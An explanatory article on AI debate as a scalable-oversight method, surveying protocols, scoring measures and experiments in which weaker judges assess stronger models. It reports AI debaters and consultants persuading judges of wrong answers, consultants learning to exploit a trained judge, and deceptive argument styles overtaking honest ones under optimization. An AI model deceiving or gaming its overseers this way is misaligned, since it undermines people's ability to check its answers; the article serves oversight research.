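# Whether AI judges can tell which side of a debate is correct

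## What a debate judge decides, and how its reliability is measured

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person or another language model, and it usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check. Researchers now study it as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Training models to win debates should push them toward honesty if judges reliably pick the true answer, but it will teach them to argue smoothly if judges pick whoever does that best.

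### The protocol and its purpose

Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly scored kinds of output more common. This works as long as people can recognize a good output. For example, a person can recognize a good backflip by a robot without being able to control the robot. But a person may miss a subtle flaw in a wrong answer to a hard question. Irving and colleagues proposed giving a second model an incentive to point out the flaw. Since the second model may be wrong about the flaw, the first model can reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

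Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two models, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only how long a passport takes, rather than compare every destination. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays at a superhuman level, is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end. Debate works this way only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported this claim with analogies from complexity theory, but left it to experiments to test whether it holds for real judges.

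The original game has five steps:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts the models to win more often.

Once training is over, a user needs only the answer from step 2. The debate itself exists to produce a training signal.

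Experiments tighten this procedure so that researchers can mark the verdict right or wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took reading-comprehension questions with known correct answers, paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one answer to each debater. The debaters wrote at most 150 words each per round for three rounds. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could respond to the other's argument from the same round. A judge who had not read the story then chose between the two answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried sequential turns, which let the second debater rebut the first within the same round, and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in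 *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had human judges state a probability for each answer at the outset and after every round, question the debaters, and choose when to end the debate.

### Direct answering, consultancy and the choice of sides

The simplest comparison for debate is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and chooses one without hearing any argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that this controls for what the judge already knows. A human judge may already know the answer, and a language model's training data may have included the test question, so either could reach a correct verdict after a debate even if the debate didn't help. The paper's experiments use a similar comparison, in which the same judge answers once before reading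 the debate and once after.

Consultancy is like debate but without an opponent. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and gets twice the usual length limit so that the judge can read as much per round as in a debate. The researchers designed it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model defends falsehoods as readily as truths. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

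The even split between right and wrong answers makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over consultancy amounts to finding that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

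Open consultancy is a harder test because the consultant argues for the answer it believes. Fabien Roger coined the term in 2024 for a protocol that also trains the consultant to convince the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that neither their own experiments nor the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included this training. Kenton and colleagues also tested an open version of debate, in which one debater defended the answer it would have given on its own and its opponent had to defend the other. The model's own choice was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge who always trusted it would have done well.

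Many tasks, such as writing a computer program, do not come with two ready-made answers. The proposer-critic form suits these tasks. A proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides only whether the solution is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer, so that neither model has to defend a position it considers false. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the critic a reward of 1 − *r* when the proposer earns *r*, so the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution. The longer version of their protocol adds a rebuttal by the proposer.

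The judge's task differs between these designs. When a critic is free to agree, its agreement is evidence that the solution is right, and a judge can do well by copying a good critic. An opponent who must object will do so whether the solution is right or wrong, so the judge has to decide from the content of the objection whether it holds.

### Three things a verdict might track

A judge can base a verdict on which side is correct, which argument is stronger, or which speaker is more persuasive. The correct side is the one whose answer matches the known true answer. The stronger argument is the one careful readers would rate as better reasoned and supported, whether or not its conclusion is true. The more persuasive speaker is the one more likely to win the judge's verdict.

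Research on argumentation separates good reasoning from persuasiveness. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) distinguishes logical quality, which concerns whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, from rhetorical effectiveness, which includes the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal and clarity. It also includes dialectical quality, which is how well an argument helps resolve a disagreement, for instance by meeting counterarguments. An argument can do well on all three and still be wrong, because careful reasoning from incomplete evidence sometimes leads to a false conclusion.

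Suppose two debaters argue about which of two ferries, the *Marta* or the *Odile*, docked first on a stormy night in 1931. The correct answer is the *Marta*. The debater for the *Odile* produces the harbor log, which lists the *Odile* at 9:40 and the *Marta* at 9:55, and explains that the harbormaster wrote each entry as the ship tied up. Neither debater knows that the harbormaster swapped the two names. The debater for the *Marta* has no records and argues, at length and very confidently, that the *Marta* was the newer ship, that her captain was famous for his nerve in bad weather, and that no sailor in the port would have bet against her.

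Careful readers would prefer the argument from the log, so a judge who follows the stronger argument picks the *Odile*, and the researcher marks the verdict wrong. If a judge responds to confidence and picks the *Marta*, the researcher marks the verdict fully correct, although a debater's confidence has almost nothing to do with when the ships docked. That judge would switch to the *Odile* if its debater were the confident one instead, even if the true answer and the quality of the evidence stayed the same.

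Marking one verdict right or wrong doesn't show what the judge based it on. Accuracy over hundreds of debates is more informative, because swapped log entries should be rare and true answers should usually have better evidence behind them. Even then, a judge may score well by favoring the better delivery, if models argue better for true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 study that developers had trained all their debaters for honesty, among other qualities, which may make it harder for a debater to defend a false answer.

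*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns legal decisions, treats openness to persuasion, within limits, as part of a judge's job. A judge does the job badly if no argument can sway it, or if it sides with whichever advocate spoke last or spoke best.

### Scoring the verdicts

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct side. When there are two answers and the correct one comes first as often as second, a judge who guesses or always picks the first speaker scores 50% on average. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, to offset any preference for one position. For consultancy, they ran every question once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once defending the wrong one, which also keeps the chance level at 50%.

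Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the judge was, so Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% loses 0.15 points, one who gives it 50% loses 1 point, and one who gives it 10% loses 3.3. This scoring gives judges a reason to report their real degree of belief.

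In the proposer-critic form, the sides are no longer balanced, because the share of correct proposals depends on how good the proposer is. The judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong proposals it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right proposals it rejects. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more harmful when verdicts serve as training rewards, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold a reward from a good answer.

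Consider a judge who accepts every proposal, when 60.8% of proposals are right. Its accuracy is 60.8%, which looks better than guessing, yet it has not caught a single error. Macro-F1, the measure that Elasky and colleagues use, brings this out by scoring right and wrong proposals separately. For right proposals, precision is the share of accepted proposals that are right, here 0.608, and recall is the share of right proposals that the judge accepts, here 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

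F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.608 × 1 / 1.608 = 0.756

The judge never identifies a wrong proposal, so its F1 for wrong proposals is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.756 and 0, which is 0.378.

Kenton and colleagues chose another measure for their 2026 training study, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It uses the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

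MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0 means the verdicts give no information about which proposals are right. The researchers preferred it to accuracy because it uses all four counts, depends less on the share of right proposals, and falls if a judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh. The table compares the judge who accepts every proposal with an invented judge who is equally accurate but is more likely to accept right proposals than wrong ones. Both assess 1,000 proposals, of which 608 are right and 392 are wrong.

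| Measure | Accepts every proposal | Accepts 400 right and 184 wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 46.9% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 34.2% |
| F1 on right proposals | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| F1 on wrong proposals | 0 | 0.515 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.187 |

One weakness of macro-F1 is that it partly reflects how often a judge says yes. If half the proposals in a test are right, a judge who accepts at random half the time has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50, and one who accepts at random nine times in ten has about 0.40. Neither can tell right proposals from wrong ones, and the Matthews correlation is about 0 for both. A gap in macro-F1 between two protocols is therefore more convincing when the false positive and false negative rates, or the Matthews correlation, are also better for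 the protocol with the higher macro-F1.

Persuasiveness needs a separate measure. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, and nobody has to know the true answer to calculate it. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the results. They then converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

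1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters with equal Elo ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated debater a 64% chance and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%. Khan and colleagues also gave each model separate ratings for defending the correct answer and for defending the wrong one. The difference between those ratings measures how much easier it is to persuade a given judge of the correct answer than of the wrong one. Ratings change with the judge, so an Elo score measures how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge.

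### Why an accuracy figure needs its comparison

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, language-model judges that had not read the story reached 76% accuracy with debate, compared with 54% with consultancy and 48% when they answered without help. Judges that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over three-fifths of the gap between answering without help and reading the text. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the comparison with unaided judges needs care, because a debate about a hidden text also gives the judge information from that text that an unaided judge lacks.

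A judge can also be right most of the time after reading debates, but less often than before. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading the debates and 79% of the time afterward, though the drop fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

How the judge is weaker than the debaters also matters. Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge, the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also used less capable models as judges, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave only the debaters a calculator. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge, and suggested that the answer will vary with the task. High accuracy when the judge lacks a document is weak evidence that a judge would be accurate if it had every document but could not follow the reasoning.

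When models choose their own answers, the most important comparison is between the judge's accuracy and the accuracy of accepting every answer. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a person who reached 70% after careful questioning would have done better by accepting every answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school math problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have scored above 90% without any oversight.

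They propose instead to measure how much a protocol favors a model for telling the truth. Their agent score difference is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when a model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when a model argues for that. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0 however often the model is right. When two identical models debate simultaneously, the measure amounts to a form of judge accuracy, so their objection applies mainly to consultancy and to protocols that let the model pick its side.

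## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge, and questions whose answers the researchers can look up. A simple way to get both is to give the debaters a document and hide it from the judge. Since 2022 several groups have done this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fiction works well because general knowledge rarely reveals what happens in an obscure story. While QuALITY was being built, some people answered each question after reading the text for as long as they liked, and others answered after skimming it for 45 seconds. Debate experiments mostly use the questions that careful readers got right and skimmers usually got wrong.

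### Experiments with human debaters

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer to a question about a story. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and was supported by one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. Judges who reported reading the excerpts did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

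One possible explanation was that the two writers had worked independently and so had not pointed out each other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant. Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help, since the researchers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

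However, these judges could search the story for evidence themselves, and the comparison group already had the excerpts. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen quotations, which is a harder test than whether a debate helps a judge who has neither quotations nor arguments.

In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges could read only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations, and the software highlighted these so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were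 ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

This was the first clear success for debate on a realistic task, but the evidence was fairly weak. The ten-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two conditions had different mixes of participants.

The judges' mistakes suggest that debate helped because an opponent can quote the evidence a dishonest consultant leaves out. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of all consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater for the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or passage, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early.

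Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. Consultancy probably did well here because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, which would not be true of a more capable model.

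### Language models as debaters and judges

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that debates between language models could work too. They tried five models as debaters: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. All except Claude 1.3 also served as judges. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a second copy rated most likely to convince the judge.

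The debaters could also prove that their quotations were real. When a debater marked a passage as a quotation, a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled the passage verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
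| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The figures for model judges in the first three columns come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy and unaided answering on a larger set of 400. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people. The 60% for unaided humans is a rougher comparison, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The 89% is the accuracy of QuALITY's own readers on a set filtered slightly less strictly, so their accuracy on these questions would probably be higher.

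Human judges who had only read a debate were almost as accurate as people who had read the story, while model judges scored about 17 points below a model with the text. Some of that gap came from the model judges themselves, which sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite being told not to. They also did best after only one or two rounds of debate, and the accuracy of a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly after the second round.

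When humans judged debates, the debaters' errors were a bigger problem than the judges'. Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 of the human judges' mistakes and found that in 67% of the debates they misjudged, the debater for the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often the debater left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Letting the human judge ask questions during a debate did not raise accuracy.

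### Whether better debaters make judges more accurate

If debate is to remain useful as models improve, judges should become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They made 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. Some chose the best of several arguments, as above, and some revised their arguments after criticism from another model. The model that selected the arguments could not see the story, and nobody told it which answer was correct.
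2. The debaters competed in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.
3. From the results, the researchers calculated each debater's overall Elo rating, along with separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers.
4. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the researchers measured how often the judge was right.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

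When a debater faces a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled, so the judge's accuracy depends on how much better the debater argues for correct answers than for wrong ones. If *g* is the debater's Elo rating when arguing for correct answers minus its rating when arguing for wrong ones, the judge's expected accuracy is the win probability that the Elo formula gives for a rating lead of *g*.

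Suppose a debater starts with a rating of 100 when arguing for correct answers and 0 when arguing for wrong ones, and practice raises these ratings to 250 and 50. The debater has improved at both, but the difference between the ratings, *g*, has grown from 100 to 200, so expected accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. If practice had raised both ratings by 150, accuracy would have stayed at 64%. Optimizing debaters to win helps the judge only if the correct side improves more than the wrong side, as it did in these experiments.

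With consultants, the opposite happened. As they became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones. Consultants have no opponent, so no one was there to challenge the more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

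The judge's gullibility also contributed to this decline. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of these consultants were defending wrong answers, so even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted at least 80% of the wrong ones, which limits its accuracy to 60%. A more skeptical judge might have found consultancy much more useful.

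Khan and colleagues also tested whether the debate result held for human judges. People were less accurate when judging debates by the lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same for the two weaker debaters, which model judges had rated 139 points apart. Humans and models apparently find different arguments persuasive, so a debater's rating with one only imperfectly predicts its effect on the other.

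A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had reported no such benefit. The company used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 to make arguments that a judge model would find more convincing. The debaters made only opening statements and never saw each other's arguments. They became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to their ratings.

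Anthropic trained the judge to predict the correct answers from the arguments, which raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A comparison judge that saw only the questions and answer choices stayed at about 67% despite similar training. That baseline is far above chance, and measured against it, debate added roughly 6 points before the judge's training and 11 after. Anthropic also found that accuracy fell considerably when the debater defending the wrong answer was more skilled than its opponent. Most published accuracy figures don't reflect this situation because they come from debates between equally skilled copies of the same model.

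Anthropic's update attributed the lack of a trend to the limits of models at the time. Another possibility is that its debaters, all versions of Claude 2, differed less in skill than the 20 debaters that Khan and colleagues built from four different models. Arnesen and colleagues note that even in the later study, the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, which are at GPT-4 level.

Arnesen and colleagues returned to the question in September 2024, using a small model, Llama 3 8B, as the debater. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to make a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right. This also made the judge less inclined to believe any consultant. They then trained the debater on existing debate transcripts, followed by debates against itself. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, the debate continued from each,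 and training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

After this self-play training, the debater's estimated win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by only 4 points, but the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

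After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, and almost all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but the two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the trained judge, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that other judges also found convincing.

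Two later results give qualified support to the link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters raised accuracy, though more modestly than in earlier studies. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the debaters' instructions without changing the model, Qwen 2.5. They began with 35 instructions in seven styles, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they discarded the least successful half in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. Higher-rated instructions led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89.

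That correlation comes from a test with only ten questions, and one of the seven styles was deliberately inept, which probably made the correlation look stronger. In a larger run with 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the contest, but deception overtook it in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues concluded that persuasion should not be the only goal of training, because it can encourage deceptive strategies. Their result also raises the possibility that the correct side's advantage shrinks or disappears with longer optimization than most of these experiments used.

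Even if debate reliably made judges more accurate, that would be only a step toward honest models. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, Julian Michael said that researchers had shown that debate could make the judge more accurate, but had not yet used it to train more accurate models.

### Missing evidence or better judgment

A debate can help a judge who hasn't read the story by supplying the passage that settles the question, or by exposing a bad inference from the passages. A supervisor who already has all the documents would benefit only from the second kind of help, but most of the evidence from these experiments is for the first kind.

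Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters present only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and less accurate with both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The same pattern appeared in consultancy. This fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that excerpts helped human judges and arguments added nothing. In Khan and colleagues' survey of their own human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations.

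Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefits of debate by comparing it with three kinds of consultancy. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the two verdicts, accuracy rose to 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's. In debate, where the two sides could reply to each other, accuracy was 77%.

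So about 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate came from hearing a case for both answers. The last 2 points could come from rebuttal, but they could also come from the debaters' training, since the consultants had never trained against an opponent. Debates with a single round of speeches, which left no opportunity for rebuttal, were just as accurate as those with two. This result doesn't fit the original argument for debate, which relies on rebuttal. But the debaters were built on a small model and may have been poor at rebuttal.

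However, the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the human experiments by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges of debates were more accurate. It seems to matter who chooses the quotations. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that disproves its case, while a dishonest debater has to expect its opponent to find that passage. Michael and colleagues also suggest that an opponent makes unsupported claims more credible, because the judge can take some reassurance from the other side's failure to refute them. This second effect would be useful even to a judge who had the documents.

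Verified quotations give the honest side an advantage it may not have elsewhere. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. They expect that useful debates in other fields will need an equivalent, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. But a model may know things it cannot cite or easily verify, and a scientific question may depend on far more literature than one short story.

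Even a genuine quotation doesn't always show which answer is correct. One question in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues concerned an alien ship that was carrying captives. The correct answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The best objection to the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a quotation can't prove that something is absent. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer.

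Later researchers have mostly interpreted the hidden-story results cautiously. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than when they answered without the article, but not better than when they answered with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, points out that hiding information does not reduce the judge's ability to reason. GPT-4-Turbo, for instance, could have answered most of these questions by reading the story.

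## Debates in which the judge can check the answer itself

Researchers test debate without hidden evidence by using a judge model that is less capable than the debaters but sees everything they see. The judge can check the debaters' claims, for example by redoing a calculation or tracing a program line by line. Debate helps in this setting only if one debater notices something the judge would have missed and the judge can tell that the debater is right.

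### Nine tasks in 2024

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could, as in the experiments with stories. The other six, which withheld nothing from the judge, covered exam questions from many subjects, graduate-level science, grade-school math, logic puzzles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and college-level questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could view images.

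Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on the five text tasks that hid nothing. The comparison with direct answering was less favorable:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Lower |

The result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because it is the only gain among four judges and barely passes the usual threshold for significance. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They concluded that debate offered a small benefit or none. Debate and direct answering also did not differ significantly on the image questions.

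The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, and blamed 11 of the errors on the judge's faulty logic. The debater for the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. The causes were more varied in 12 misjudged debates about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater for the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that suited it.

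In many of these puzzles, the debaters narrowed the dispute as Irving and colleagues had intended, but the judge still got the last step wrong. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges lacked practice, since developers mostly train and select models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates.

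The results were more encouraging when the stronger model chose its own side. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's choice about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the choice, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, overall accuracy in open debate was about the same as in open consultancy for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

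This is possible because the model was usually right. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who loses 4 points of accuracy on the model's right choices has to gain 21 points on its wrong choices to keep overall accuracy the same. The trade may still be worthwhile in training, where wrongly accepted answers do the most harm.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found when the judge could not read the story being debated. On tasks where the judge could see all the material, all five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. But this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Skill may have mattered less because a judge who can see all the material depends less on the debaters.

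### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues obtained much stronger results in May 2026 with newer models and the proposer-critic form of debate. The critic opens by assessing the proposer's answer and agreeing or disagreeing with it, and then both models make two rounds of speeches. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

The researchers used two sets of tasks that can be marked reliably. The first was 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The second was ARC-AGI-2, 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer but not the tests or the correct solution. Each judge was a weaker model from the same developer as the debaters.

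| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
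| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not, although the experiments could have missed gains smaller than 3 to 5 points. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points. They consider that figure more reliable, so they describe the gains as 7 to 16 points.

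Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share that rejected a correct answer changed by less than 3 points. The effect looks larger as a share of the wrong answers alone. About 26% of the answers from Qwen3.5-122B were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of those after consultancy but 33% after debate.

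When Claude Opus 4.5 judged an answer without reading any speeches, it often rejected right answers that it could not have found itself. Adding the critic's opening assessment cut wrongful rejections from 21.0% of all verdicts to 0.8%, while wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

More text or computation does not explain the gains, at least on code. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, the stronger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the weaker one got worse.

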